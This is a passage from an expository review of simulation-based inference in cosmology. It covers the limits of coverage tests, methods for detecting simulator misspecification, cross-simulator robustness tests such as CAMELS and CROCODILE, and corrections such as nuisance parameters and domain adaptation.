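SBC, expected coverage and TARP all average over the prior, so overconfidence in some cases can cancel underconfidence in others. Suppose a network in the 100-measurement example reports a standard deviation of 0.081 when x̄ is positive and 0.123 when it is negative. Its 68% intervals contain the truth 58% of the time in the first case and 78% in the second, for an average of 68%. Its 95% intervals average about 94%, which is too close to 95% for a test with 200 simulations to detect the difference. But the universe has only one set of parameter values, and if the true value is well above zero, the network is overconfident every time.

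Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026), in *Coverage is not enough*, looked for errors of this kind in estimates of f_NL, a cosmological parameter that describes how far the irregularities of the early universe depart from a bell curve. The simplest theories of the universe's first moments predict a value near zero, and the Planck satellite measured −0.9 ± 5.1. The researchers trained ratio-estimation networks on 800 simulations with f_NL between −300 and 300, and used another 200 for validation. They then applied the networks to 1,000 simulations with f_NL = 0 and compared the results with those from a conventional likelihood formula that assumes bell-curve scatter.

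The networks used the power spectrum, the bispectrum (which measures patterns among triplets of points), a set of wavelet coefficients that capture more complex patterns, and combinations of these. All the networks passed SBC and TARP. Alokda and colleagues had chosen the network settings from 300 trials by their SBC results, which makes passing SBC weaker evidence, but networks chosen by the ordinary training loss also passed. The table gives the share of the 1,000 simulations in which the interval contained the true value of zero.

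| Data used | Formula, 68% interval | Formula, 95% interval | Network, 68% interval | Network, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power spectrum | 71% | 97% | 58% | 93% |
| Bispectrum | 72% | 99% | 60% | 95% |
| Power spectrum and bispectrum | 71% | 97% | 62% | 96% |
| Wavelet coefficients | 70% | 97% | 59% | 91% |
| All three | 73% | 98% | 60% | 91% |

Chance would move a 68% figure by only about 1.5 points, so the networks' shortfall at that level is real, but it doesn't prove that the posteriors are wrong. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains that even exact Bayesian inference has the stated coverage only on average over the prior. With a single measurement instead of 100, the exact 95% interval in the running example would contain the truth 99.4% of the time if θ were 0, but only 78% of the time if θ were 2. Alokda and colleagues therefore use coverage figures to compare methods and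 not as an absolute standard. The effect shrinks as data accumulate, and it is a weak explanation for the shortfall on the power spectrum. The power spectrum's scatter passed all six of their tests for a bell curve, so the formula should be close to correct there, and it covered the truth 71% of the time against the network's 58%.

Using the power spectrum and bispectrum together should normally give a tighter constraint than using either alone. In Alokda and colleagues' tests, it did so in 84.3% of the simulations with the formula, but in only 6.7% with the network. An anonymous referee suggested that the network's separate constraints might have been unusually good, making them harder to improve on. Alokda and colleagues therefore compared the network's joint result with the formula's separate ones, and the difference was too small to explain the failure. They call the joint posteriors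 underconfident. But the network's 68% intervals were wider than the formula's and still missed the truth more often, so their centres must also have been less accurate. Choosing the method with wider posteriors would therefore not have been safer here.

The validation simulations were unlikely to reveal a problem near f_NL = 0. Planck's result puts f_NL between roughly −11 and 9, about 3% of the range the networks trained on, so only about seven of the 200 validation simulations would fall there. In a talk of the same title, Alokda (2026) said that coverage is enough in theory, but that finding such errors requires sampling each part of the prior many times, which may take more simulations than the training did.

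Some newer methods are designed to use simulations more efficiently. *Trustworthy scientific inference with generative models* (2025) describes a procedure that runs simulations across the whole parameter range, records whether each interval contained the true value, and trains a classifier to predict how often intervals will do so at any given parameter value. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) tests an algorithm around the observed data instead of across the whole prior. *RECAP* (2026) proves a bound on the coverage error at a fixed parameter value. One term in the bound is roughly one divided by the number of simulations that effectively contribute to calibration at that value, so the guarantee is weak where simulations are sparse.

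### The simulator sets the exam

In all these tests, as in any score on held-out simulated data, the simulator produces both the inputs and the correct answers, and running more simulations would not remove this limit. Talts and colleagues say that SBC checks only the computation, and Modrák and colleagues add that it cannot detect a difference between the statistical model and the process behind the real data. Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, say that the justification for SBI depends on how faithful the simulator is and how well the network generalizes from its training examples. Coverage tests assess only the network, and only for data like those the simulator produces.

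The instrument reads 0.3 too high, but a network trained on data without this offset still passes SBC, expected coverage and TARP, because the test data have no offset either. On measurements from the real instrument, the network's 95% intervals would contain the truth about 15% of the time.

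## Finding out whether the simulations resemble the sky

Researchers have to compare simulations with real observations to find a fault like the unnoticed offset of 0.3. This kind of fault is called model misspecification, although the usual definition does not cover this case.

### What makes a simulator wrong

*Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference*, a review of recent methods, gives the usual definition that a simulator is misspecified if no setting of its parameters produces data with the same distribution as the real data. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) shows that this definition misses some errors, using an example much like the 100-measurement one. Suppose θ is really 0.50 and the instrument adds 0.3. A simulator without the offset reproduces the real data perfectly when θ is set to 0.80, so it isn't misspecified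 by the usual definition, even though it leads to an estimate of 0.80 instead of 0.50.

Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, use a stricter definition. Let P_θ be the simulator with parameter setting θ, Θ the set of all allowed settings, and P\* the process that produced the real data. The simulator is misspecified if

P\* ∉ {P_θ : θ ∈ Θ}

or in words, if the real process is not one that the simulator can represent. Here P\* means the whole process, including hidden quantities and causes, and not just the distribution of the data that come out. The offset now counts as a fault, because in reality 0.80 came from 0.50 plus 0.3, and no setting of θ describes that.

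They distinguish four kinds of misspecification. Structural misspecification occurs when the physics is incomplete. In 1998 two teams trying to measure how quickly the expansion of the universe was slowing down found that it was speeding up. Their model had left out what is now called dark energy. Numerical misspecification occurs when a computer approximates equations it cannot solve exactly, for example by using simplified rules for anything smaller than its grid. Distributional misspecification is a wrong assumption about randomness, such as assuming bell-curve noise when the real noise has more extreme values. Observational misspecification concerns the instrument or the selection of objects, and includes the offset.

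Researchers know about many of the faults in their own simulators. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Inferring Weak Lensing Shear* (2026), a paper on training networks to measure lensing distortions in images of galaxies, lists several. The simulated noise is independent from pixel to pixel and follows a bell curve, all the galaxies have the same redshift (a measure of distance), and the distortion is constant across each image. The last two come from limits in the simulation software. The paper leaves the effect of such faults on the results to future work.

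Cruz-Martinez and colleagues call these known unknowns, and consider them fairly harmless as long as researchers estimate their size correctly. But that estimate can be wrong. For example, astronomers infer the distances of most galaxies from their colours, after calibrating the method on a smaller sample with precisely measured distances. If bright, nearby galaxies are overrepresented in that sample, the calibration is biased, and the stated uncertainty does not include that bias.

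### Visible faults and harmful faults

A fault may be detectable in the data or not, and it may spoil the answer or not. The 100-measurement example can illustrate all four combinations.

| How the real instrument differs from the simulator | Can the data reveal it? | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| It reads 0.3 too high | No | The estimate moves by three posterior standard deviations |
| Its noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1 | Yes | 95% intervals contain the truth about 81% of the time |
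| It rounds each reading to one decimal place | Yes | Negligible |
| Its noise is the sum of two independent sources instead of one, with the same total variance | No | None |

The larger noise is easy to see because it gives a standard deviation near 1.5, while sets of 100 simulated measurements nearly always have one between 0.8 and 1.2. The noise does not bias the estimate, but it makes the posterior too narrow. *Accurate field-level weak lensing inference for precision cosmology* (2023) found the same pattern in simulated lensing maps, where an incorrect bell-curve model gave unbiased amplitudes for the matter power spectrum but uncertainties on the cosmological parameters that were too small.

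The offset is the dangerous case, because the network's 95% intervals then contain the truth only about 15% of the time. Comparing the observed average with the averages in the training simulations would not reveal it. The simulator draws θ from a broad prior, so the simulated averages are spread around zero with a standard deviation of about 1.0, and the observed average of 0.80 is within one standard deviation. The offset would have to be about 1.5, which is 15 times the width of the posterior, for the observed average to reach two standard deviations.

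### Comparing real data with simulated data

A posterior predictive check is more demanding because it uses only simulations that agree with the fitted parameters. Diao, Dai and Seljak (2025), in *Detecting Modeling Bias with Continuous Time Flow Models on Weak Lensing Maps*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw many parameter values from the posterior.
2. Simulate a new dataset with each.
3. Choose a test statistic, which can be any number computed from a dataset, and calculate it for the real data and for every simulated dataset.
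4. Find the fraction of simulated values that exceed the real one. A fraction close to 0 or 1 suggests that the simulator is wrong.

The check shows almost no sign of the offset when the test statistic is the average. The new simulated averages centre on 0.792 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and about 48% of them exceed 0.80. This is because the posterior for θ has already shifted to fit the offset. Using the standard deviation of the readings instead would readily reveal the noisier instrument, but still not the offset. A posterior predictive check can detect only faults that alter the chosen statistic in a way that changing the parameters cannot reproduce.

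A classifier two-sample test doesn't require researchers to choose a statistic. They train a classifier to tell real data from simulated data, and if it does better than chance on new examples, the two differ. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues warn that a tiny difference can be enough for very high accuracy. For example, a classifier could recognize data from the instrument that rounds its readings every time by the missing decimal places, although rounding typically moves the average by only 0.003. If the classifier can't tell the two apart, that is only weak evidence that they match, since it may have been badly trained. The test also needs many real examples, which cosmologists can get only by cutting their one sky into patches.

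Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two sets of data are. It relies on a kernel, a function k that gives the similarity of two data points, often exp(−(a − b)² / 2σ²) for points a and b. With x standing for simulated points and y for real ones,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

MMD² is zero when the two distributions match and grows as points in the same set become more alike than points in different sets. It depends heavily on the kernel width σ. For bell curves with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, MMD² is about 0.034 when σ is 1 but only 0.0001 when σ is 10. With 100 points in each set, chance alone would shift the second figure by more than 0.0001, so a test using the wide kernel would miss a difference that is detectable with the narrow one.

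For large datasets, researchers can apply MMD to a network's summary statistics. *Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference* describes a method that trains the network so that the summaries of simulated data form a standard bell curve, then measures how far the summaries of real data lie from that curve. The method works for many kinds of data and doesn't need retraining for each new observation. But it depends on which information the summaries retain, and an average of 0.80 would fall well within the bell curve.

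### Searching whole maps for signs of trouble

Out-of-distribution data are data unlike anything in the training set. One way to find them is to train a density model, a network that estimates how probable a dataset is under the simulator, and flag observations whose estimated probability is unusual.

Unusually high probability densities are suspicious too. If all 100 readings were exactly 0.80, their density under the simulator with θ = 0.80 would be about e⁵⁰ times that of a normal set of readings, because every reading is at the centre, but no one would believe that the instrument had produced them. Diao and colleagues used this idea to choose between three simulators with different noise levels. They compared each artificial observation's density under each simulator with the typical density of that simulator's own maps, and identified the correct simulator for all 304 observations.

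Many lensing simulations have a structural fault: they model only dark matter and leave out ordinary matter, such as the gas that black holes blow out of galaxies. In their main test, Diao and colleagues generated 304 maps with dark matter only and 1,024 with a model of ordinary matter added, all with the same cosmological parameters, and checked which methods could tell them apart. The table gives the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen map with ordinary matter as more suspicious than a randomly chosen map without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. Maps with more galaxies have less noise, and 30 galaxies per square arcminute is roughly what the Rubin Observatory aims for.

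| Method | 30 galaxies per square arcminute | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching on the whole map | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Diffusion model on the whole map | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Scattering transform (112 wavelet-based numbers) | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Neural network summary (128 numbers) | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Flow matching and diffusion models both turn the map into pure noise in small steps and track how its probability changes along the way. They have the advantage of using the whole map. The neural summary did little better than guessing, although it was about as long as the scattering transform's summary. Diao and colleagues had trained it to keep whatever helps measure the cosmological parameters, so it discarded features that might have revealed the fault. They add that discarding these features does not protect the analysis, because an effect of ordinary matter that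 resembles a change in the parameters survives the compression and biases the answer.

These scores are upper limits, because the test assumed that the cosmological parameters were known exactly. But each map covered only about 12 square degrees, and real surveys cover thousands. With 60 square degrees, flow matching identified every faulty sample. The type of density model also matters. When Diao and colleagues blurred some maps, halved the values in others and blanked out half the blocks in a third set, flow matching detected all of the altered maps, while an older normalizing flow called GLOW assigned them the wrong probabilities.

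*FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that shows the same conflict between measuring and checking. In the first phase, entrants estimated cosmological parameters from simulated lensing maps. In the second, which ran until October 2026, they had to pick out maps made under different physical assumptions, without having seen any examples. The organizers first tried some simple methods. A neural network did better than the power spectrum at estimating parameters, scoring 8.7 against 4.6, but worse at detecting the altered maps. The detection score is the average share of altered maps caught when the false alarm rate is between 0.1% and 5%. The power spectrum had the highest score, 0.214, which means it missed nearly four altered maps in five. An autoencoder (a network that compresses and then rebuilds each map) scored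 0.131, the neural network 0.105 and random guessing 0.013.

Simulations tend to be more reliable at large scales, where gravity dominates, than at small ones, where gas and exploding stars matter more. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Cosmology with Scale-Dependent Normalizing Flows* (Akhmetzhanova, Cuesta-Lazaro and Mishra-Sharma, 2025) presents a detector for finding the scale at which simulations and data start to disagree. It was tested on CAMELS, a collection that includes several suites of simulations that model small-scale physics differently. A network learned to compress maps from one suite, Astrid, into 40 numbers at any chosen level of blurring, and a normalizing flow learned how probable those numbers were. Maps from two other suites, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, stood in for real observations.

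They ranked the probability of each new map against the probabilities of the Astrid maps, so a suite that matched Astrid would have an average percentile of about 50. On heavily blurred maps of total matter, SIMBA's average was above 50, but it fell to about 20 when fine detail was included. IllustrisTNG's average fell only to about 45. On detailed gas maps, both averages were below 20. A single map at the 20th percentile would not be unusual, but these are averages over 405 maps per suite.

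Akhmetzhanova and colleagues also measured how much the parameter estimates degraded, using the area between the actual coverage curve and the diagonal, which can range from 0 to 0.5. The area was less than 0.05 on blurred maps, about 0.1 on detailed maps of total matter, and between 0.15 and 0.25 on detailed gas maps. Stronger warnings tended to come with larger errors, but not always. On the gas maps, IllustrisTNG looked more like Astrid than SIMBA did, yet its parameter estimates were considerably worse than SIMBA's.

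The choice of error measure can change the conclusion. In an earlier version of the work, Akhmetzhanova and colleagues used a different measure and found only mild bias for SIMBA's total-matter maps, although the detector clearly flagged them. They noted that this measure did not penalize errors that all lie in the same direction. With the coverage-based measure, the bias in total-matter maps grew at small scales.

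### Splitting the data along physical lines

Data from a second instrument can reveal an offset that no test on the first instrument's data would find. Suppose two instruments each take 200 measurements of θ, and one of them reads 0.3 too high. Each average has a standard error of 1/√200, or 0.071, so the difference between them has a standard error of 0.1. The expected difference is therefore three standard errors, or three sigma.

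Splitting the 400 measurements at random would reveal nothing, because each half would contain about the same share of faulty readings. The researcher has to guess where a fault might lie and divide the data there. Even then, the comparison does not identify the faulty instrument, and it cannot detect an offset that both instruments share. A three-sigma difference is not conclusive either. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recall an excess of photon pairs at the Large Hadron Collider in 2015 that reached 3.9 sigma before it disappeared. Running many checks also makes false alarms more likely. If 20 independent checks each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%.

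Cosmologists make this kind of split when they compare the early universe with the late one. The best-known result is the disagreement over the Hubble constant, the universe's present expansion rate. The standard cosmological model, fitted to the microwave background, predicts 67.24 ± 0.35 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.26 million light years). Astronomers can also measure the rate more directly with a distance ladder. They use geometric distances to nearby objects to calibrate certain types of star, then use those stars to calibrate brighter objects, such as supernovae, that are visible much farther away. Casertano, Anand and colleagues (2025) combined many such measurements in *The Local Distance Network* and found 73.50 ± 0.81. The difference of 6.26 is 7.1 times its combined uncertainty, which is far too large to be due to chance.

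Casertano and colleagues invited experts from competing groups, who voted on which methods to include in the main result before calculating anything. Removing either of the two main types of calibrating star from the local data barely changed the result. Replacing the supernovae with measurements based on whole galaxies changed it by less than 0.1, but doubled the uncertainty. A fault in any one of these methods is therefore an unlikely explanation.

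An independent measurement is less decisive. A massive galaxy can bend the light of a bright object behind it into several images. The light for each image takes a different time to reach us, and the delays depend on the universe's expansion rate. In *TDCOSMO 2026*, Birrer, Cappellari and colleagues (2026) studied 11 such systems, kept the result hidden until the analysis was complete, and found an expansion rate of 71.1 with an uncertainty of about 2.4. This is about one standard deviation below the distance-ladder value and 1.7 above the microwave background value. Combining it with two other methods that do not use the distance ladder leaves a 2.7-sigma disagreement with the microwave background. The drop from 7.1 sigma partly reflects lower precision, so it does not show that the distance ladder is wrong. But much of the statistical strength of the Hubble tension comes from the ladder.

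Cosmologists disagree about the cause. *Late Time Dynamical Dark Energy and the CMB-Distance Ladder Tension* (2026) maintains that the ladder measurements are not yet settled. *The local void model for the Hubble and BAO tensions* (2026) treats them as sound, because the tension also appears in measurements that don't use the usual stars and supernovae. The paper explores whether we live in an unusually empty region that distorts the local expansion rate. Others suspect that the standard model is missing some physics.

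### Which link is at fault

A mismatch between simulations and observations could come from an error in the physical theory, the numerical approximations, the model of the instrument or the network. In 2011 the OPERA experiment appeared to detect neutrinos travelling faster than light because its timing equipment was faulty. Dust or bad calibration could also have explained the unexpected supernova measurements of 1998, and astronomers accepted dark energy only after checking such alternatives.

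In 2014 researchers attributed a real signal to the wrong source. They were using BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, to look for B-modes, a swirling pattern in the polarization of the microwave background that gravitational waves from the universe's first moments would produce. *BICEP2 I* (2014) announced a detection, which the team took as evidence of those waves. The pattern was too strong to be noise, but dust in our galaxy also emits polarized light, and there was more of it than the team had allowed for.

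BICEP2's data alone could not easily show whether its signal came from dust or gravitational waves. According to *BICEP2 II* (2014), its 500 detectors all observed at 150 gigahertz. The two can produce similar patterns at one frequency, but dust becomes much more prominent at higher ones. The Planck satellite had mapped the sky at 353 gigahertz, where dust dominates. *Planck 2015 results. XX. Constraints on inflation* (2015) recounts how researchers scaled the dust signal down to 150 gigahertz and found that it could account for everything BICEP2 had seen.

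The two teams then analysed their data together. *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (2015) reports that the pattern at 150 gigahertz clearly matched the one at 353 gigahertz. The teams found strong evidence for dust and no statistically significant evidence for gravitational waves. Greater sensitivity at 150 gigahertz would have made the original detection look even more certain without revealing its source.

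### Right for the wrong reason

A simulator can also match every available observation and still be wrong. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues conclude that no test can confirm that a model is correctly specified, because tests compare only output data, and different processes can produce the same data.

The galaxies that Birrer and colleagues used to measure the expansion rate provide an exact example. If a uniform sheet of matter is added to the model of such a galaxy and the other quantities are rescaled, the images stay exactly the same but the predicted delays change. The delay between two images is

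Δt = (1 − κ) × λ × (D/c) × Δτ

where κ describes extra matter along the line of sight, λ the sheet within the galaxy itself, c the speed of light, and Δτ the difference between the two light paths in a model without any sheet. D is a combination of distances that is inversely proportional to the Hubble constant. The images determine Δτ but not λ. If λ is really 0.9 and an astronomer assumes that it is 1, D comes out 10% too small and the Hubble constant 11% too large, so a true value of 67 would appear as 74. That error is larger than the whole Hubble tension, and no comparison of real and simulated images could detect it, whatever network or test statistic was used.

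To do this, Birrer and colleagues use a different kind of data, the speeds of stars inside each galaxy, which depend on the galaxy's mass in a different way. They also estimate κ by counting the galaxies near the line of sight and comparing the counts with simulations. Interpreting the stars' speeds requires another model, which assumes that each galaxy is symmetrical about an axis.

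## When simulations disagree, and how analyses are corrected

Researchers can test how much a network's answer depends on the choice of simulator, although no test can prove a simulator right. They train the network on one group's simulations and test it on another's. The second simulator stands in for the real universe, but its parameters are known, so researchers can check the network's answers. If the network fails, it is unreliable whenever the sky differs from its training data as much as the two simulators differ from each other. Success is weaker evidence about how the network will perform on real data, because the sky may differ from both simulators.

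### Different rules for gas, stars and black holes

Many of these tests use CAMELS (Cosmology and Astrophysics with MachinE Learning Simulations), a collection of thousands of simulated universes, each a box roughly 120 million light years across in the original version. Its suites all calculate gravity from the same well-known equations, but they treat gas, stars and black holes differently from one another because no simulation on this scale can follow them in detail. A single element of gas has about 19 million times the mass of the Sun, enough to make millions of stars. Programmers therefore write rules for when gas inside an element turns into stars, how strongly exploding stars push the remaining gas away, and how growing black holes heat or expel it. Astronomers call these rules subgrid models and refer to the heating and pushing as feedback.

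Different rules can lead to very different results. Nagamine, Oku and colleagues (2026), in *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite*, cite a study of how far ordinary matter ends up from the dark matter it started next to. About 10% of it ends up more than a megaparsec away in the IllustrisTNG and Astrid suites, compared with about 40% in SIMBA.

The first two suites, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, each provide 1,000 training simulations that vary the matter share Ωm, the clumpiness σ8 and four parameters that control the strength of feedback. A network trained on one suite therefore learns from a range of feedback strengths but only one set of rules.

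### A measurement from one galaxy

Villaescusa-Navarro, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Cosmology with one galaxy?*, trained networks to estimate Ωm from 17 properties of a single simulated galaxy, such as the mass of its stars and the proportion of heavy elements in them. The typical error was 0.034 on galaxies from 50 IllustrisTNG simulations that were not used in training. Always guessing the middle of the allowed range (0.1 to 0.5) would give an error of about 0.115. The networks learned nothing useful about σ8.

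Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues suggest a physical reason for this success. Changing Ωm changes how much dark matter galaxies contain, which affects their properties in a different way than feedback does. But networks trained on one suite did not work on the other, because IllustrisTNG and SIMBA galaxies differ too much. The link between Ωm and a galaxy's properties may well exist in nature, but each network learned the form it takes under one suite's model of galaxy physics, and real galaxies may not match either model.

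De Santi, Shao and colleagues had more success using whole catalogues of galaxies as input in *Robust field-level likelihood-free inference with galaxies* (2023). They trained separate networks on IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and Astrid, then tested each on the other suites and on two further simulators. Nagamine and colleagues recount that only the Astrid network generalized well. De Santi's team attributed this mainly to the Astrid network's more varied training catalogues, which contained between about 30 and 5,000 galaxies per box. When they tested the IllustrisTNG network on a simulator called Magneticum, it returned an Ωm between 0.10 and 0.15 almost regardless of the true value, which was as high as 0.5 in some catalogues.

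### The CROCODILE test

Nagamine and colleagues ran a similar test in September 2026 with CROCODILE, a simulator that models feedback differently from the older suites. Those suites base the winds from exploding stars on properties of the whole galaxy or its surrounding dark matter. CROCODILE bases feedback on the local density and temperature of the gas, with the strength of the feedback calibrated on detailed simulations of the bubbles that exploding stars create.

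The researchers applied a network to 201 CROCODILE simulations without retraining it. Another team had trained the network on 1,024 IllustrisTNG simulations to estimate Ωm and σ8 from the positions and velocities of galaxies. On new IllustrisTNG simulations, its typical errors were 0.035 for Ωm and 0.093 for σ8. The table shows its errors on CROCODILE and the ratio of those errors to the uncertainties the network predicted. That ratio should be about 1. The ratios for all 201 simulations exclude the three worst cases for each parameter.

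| CROCODILE simulations | Ωm error | σ8 error | Ωm error ÷ stated uncertainty | σ8 error ÷ stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 201 | 0.132 | 0.124 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| The 155 within the training range | 0.053 | 0.107 | 2.1 | 4.7 |

Across all 201 simulations, the network did no better than always guessing the average value of each parameter. In several simulations with a true Ωm between 0.35 and 0.5, it predicted 0.07 to 0.12. Nearly all these extreme failures came from the 46 simulations (23%) that contained more galaxies than any in the training set.

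An astronomer could catch those cases by counting the galaxies. The σ8 problem is harder to catch because the stated uncertainties were still far too small when the number of galaxies was within the training range. The network had only small biases and roughly correct uncertainties on 27 simulations that used CROCODILE's default settings, so Nagamine and colleagues would have missed the failure if they had tested only those settings.

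One of their experiments shows how a programming choice can shift a network's estimate of a cosmological parameter. A setting in CROCODILE controls how many star particles the program makes from each gas particle. Raising it from one to four, with the same cosmological parameters and starting conditions, increased the number of galaxies from about 5,100 to 9,200. A likely reason is that lighter star particles release energy in smaller packets, which regulate star formation less effectively. The network's estimate of σ8 rose from 0.74 to 0.89, about 2.5 times its stated uncertainty, although the true σ8 had not changed.

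### SimBIG's unfamiliar catalogues

SimBIG, the galaxy-clustering project, has its own collection of unfamiliar test cases. Pierre and colleagues describe three sets of artificial catalogues. The first 500 catalogues come from the simulator that produced the training data. Another 500 use the same gravity simulations, but a different program to find clumps of dark matter and simpler rules for placing galaxies in them. The last 1,000 use different gravity simulations as well. For each catalogue, the researchers calculate

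(μ − θ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the network's posterior and θ is the true value. The spread of results should be the same for all three sets.

An earlier SimBIG analysis had failed this test. It summarized each catalogue with 3,677 wavelet coefficients, which measure structure at different scales and directions, and its estimates of σ8 were biased on both unfamiliar sets. Discarding small scales largely removed the bias, but when the team analysed the real BOSS survey, networks that had scored about equally well on held-out simulations gave very different posteriors for the same data.

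Pierre and colleagues turned this into a test. They measure the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs of posteriors and compare it with the usual value for simulated data. Networks that fit the training data equally well can still behave differently outside it, so a large divergence suggests that the observation is out of distribution. A small divergence is less informative, since networks trained on the same simulations can share an error.

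### Adding nuisance parameters

The most direct repair is to add the suspected fault to the simulator as a nuisance parameter. In the 100-measurement example, the readings average 0.80, the true θ is 0.50, and the instrument reads 0.3 too high. Suppose the researcher doesn't know about the offset but allows for one, with a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. The average reading then has a variance of 0.01 from noise and 0.09 from the possible offset:

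posterior mean = (0.80 / 0.10) / (1 + 1 / 0.10) = 0.73

posterior standard deviation = 1 / √(1 + 1 / 0.10) = 0.30

The truth now lies within one standard deviation of the estimate, but the posterior is three times as wide as before. Even unlimited measurements would reduce the width only to 0.29, because they cannot separate the offset from θ. The correction also depends on a realistic prior for the offset. If the researcher had assumed a typical offset of 0.05, the result would have been 0.79 ± 0.11, still 2.6 standard deviations from the truth.

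In cosmology, each nuisance parameter also requires more simulations, and the actual fault may be one that nobody thought to include. The IllustrisTNG network was trained on simulations that varied 35 parameters, and it still failed the CROCODILE test. For Ωm, though, most of the error came from extrapolating to larger numbers of galaxies. Nagamine and colleagues found no sign that particular unfamiliar feedback rules increased it. This fits with the Astrid result and suggests that training data covering a wide enough range of outcomes may not need exactly the right rules.

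Researchers can also combine several imperfect simulators. In particle physics, *Many Wrongs Make a Right* (Benevedes, 2026) uses many biased simulations to estimate what fraction of collisions come from the process under study. The method greatly reduced the bias and gave accurate uncertainties in a simple example and a semi-realistic measurement of Higgs boson pairs. It depends on the biased simulations together containing enough of the truth.

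### Discarding fragile statistics

Another option is to use only the data that simulators can be expected to model accurately. Cosmologists have long done this by ignoring small scales, where gas matters most. This makes their results less precise, because small scales contain a great deal of information.

Pierre and colleagues made the selection more precise. They averaged each of the 3,677 coefficients separately in the first two SimBIG test sets, which share the same cosmological parameters, and discarded any coefficient whose two averages differed by more than one standard deviation. Some differed by as much as 12 standard deviations. The cut removed just under half the coefficients, most of them at small scales, but kept some that link small scales to larger ones.

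The selection made the results much more consistent across the test sets, including the third, which was not used in the selection. But the networks still gave conflicting posteriors for the real survey. Comparing two simulators can show which statistics are sensitive to the differences between them, but the real data may differ from both in some other way.

### Making simulated and real data look alike

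Domain adaptation trains a network to use features that simulated and real data have in common. As a second step, Pierre and colleagues trained a further network, η, to transform the remaining coefficients s. The training loss has two parts:

L = −Σ log q(θᵢ | η(sᵢ)) + λ × MMD²(simulated η(sᵢ), observed η(s))

The first part is the usual loss for posterior estimation. The second penalizes the distance between the transformed simulations and the transformed observation, measured by maximum mean discrepancy. The number λ sets the balance between the two parts.

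If λ is too small, the observation stays outside the training distribution. If λ is too large, η gives nearly the same output for every catalogue, and the posteriors match only because they have all collapsed to the prior. Pierre and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 1,000 and chose 1, the smallest value that sharply reduced the spread between networks. When they repeated the analysis with a narrower prior on Ωm, the estimate did not move to the centre of the new prior, which it would have done if the posterior had collapsed.

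The corrected analysis gives Ωm = 0.32 ± 0.02 and σ8 = 0.80 ± 0.02, with uncertainties 1.4 and 3.1 times smaller than those from a standard power spectrum analysis. The correction moved the estimates substantially and made the posterior slightly narrower, even though the team had discarded nearly half the coefficients. Pierre and colleagues attribute the narrowing to closer agreement among the ten networks combined in the final posterior. That is plausible, but networks can agree more closely without being more accurate. The σ8 bias disappeared on the third test set, which is better evidence that the correction worked.

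The repair takes a lot of computation, because researchers must train many networks at different values of λ, and η is specific to one observation. It also makes the result harder to interpret, because the transformed coefficients no longer describe structure at known scales, as the original ones did.

Matching simulated and real data can also remove a difference that should be kept. Suppose an instrument measures thousands of objects, 100 times each. In the simulations, the objects' true values θ average zero, so the readings do too, but the real readings average 0.3. Domain adaptation might shift the real readings down by 0.3, which would be correct if the instrument had an offset of 0.3. But a perfect instrument would produce the same readings if the objects' true values averaged 0.3, and then the shift would make every estimate wrong.

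Jang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference*, try to reduce this risk. They train one network to make simulated data look real and another to turn the result back into simulated data. They require the posterior network to still recover the original parameters after this round trip. The method improved results more consistently than ordinary domain adaptation on a simulated pendulum and on a laboratory wind tunnel and light tunnel. It needs many real observations, but not their true parameter values.

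### A mixed result for galaxy clusters

Ntampaka, Ćiprijanović and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Adaptable*, tested domain adaptation on a problem that already has a good conventional solution. Astronomers can estimate a galaxy cluster's mass with a simple formula that uses the mass of its hot gas multiplied by the gas temperature. The researchers trained networks on the temperature and distribution of the gas in 1,041 clusters from the Magneticum simulation, then tested them on 986 views of clusters from another simulation, IllustrisTNG.

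One network was trained in the ordinary way. Another was trained on copies of the clusters with altered temperatures and gas masses, in the hope that this wider range would include IllustrisTNG. A third used domain adaptation, learning to reconstruct the gas data from both simulators but to estimate masses only for Magneticum.

| Method | Scatter on Magneticum | Scatter on IllustrisTNG | Bias on IllustrisTNG |
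|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional formula | 7.38% | 5.39% | None, after calibration |
| Ordinary network | 6.10% | 7.45% | About 5% too low |
| Network with altered copies | 7.83% | 8.39% | About 5% too low |
| Domain adaptation | 7.67% | 7.59% | About 7% too low |

The ordinary network beat the formula by 17% on familiar clusters but did about 40% worse on unfamiliar ones. Ntampaka and colleagues had refitted the formula to the IllustrisTNG clusters without recalibrating the networks, which somewhat favours the formula. Training on altered copies did not help. The domain-adapted network had nearly the same scatter on both simulators, so its performance on familiar clusters was a fair guide to its scatter on new ones, but it had the largest bias. Its internal representations of the two sets of clusters overlapped almost completely, so overlap alone does not guarantee accurate answers.

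### Calibrating on cases with known answers

Astronomers could remove these biases by comparing the estimates with cluster masses from weak lensing. Calibration would also work for the faulty instrument. If a researcher used it to measure a reference object of known value 100 times, they could estimate the offset to within about 0.1. Subtracting an estimated offset of 0.3 would give a posterior of about 0.49 ± 0.14. This assumes that the instrument has the same offset for both objects.

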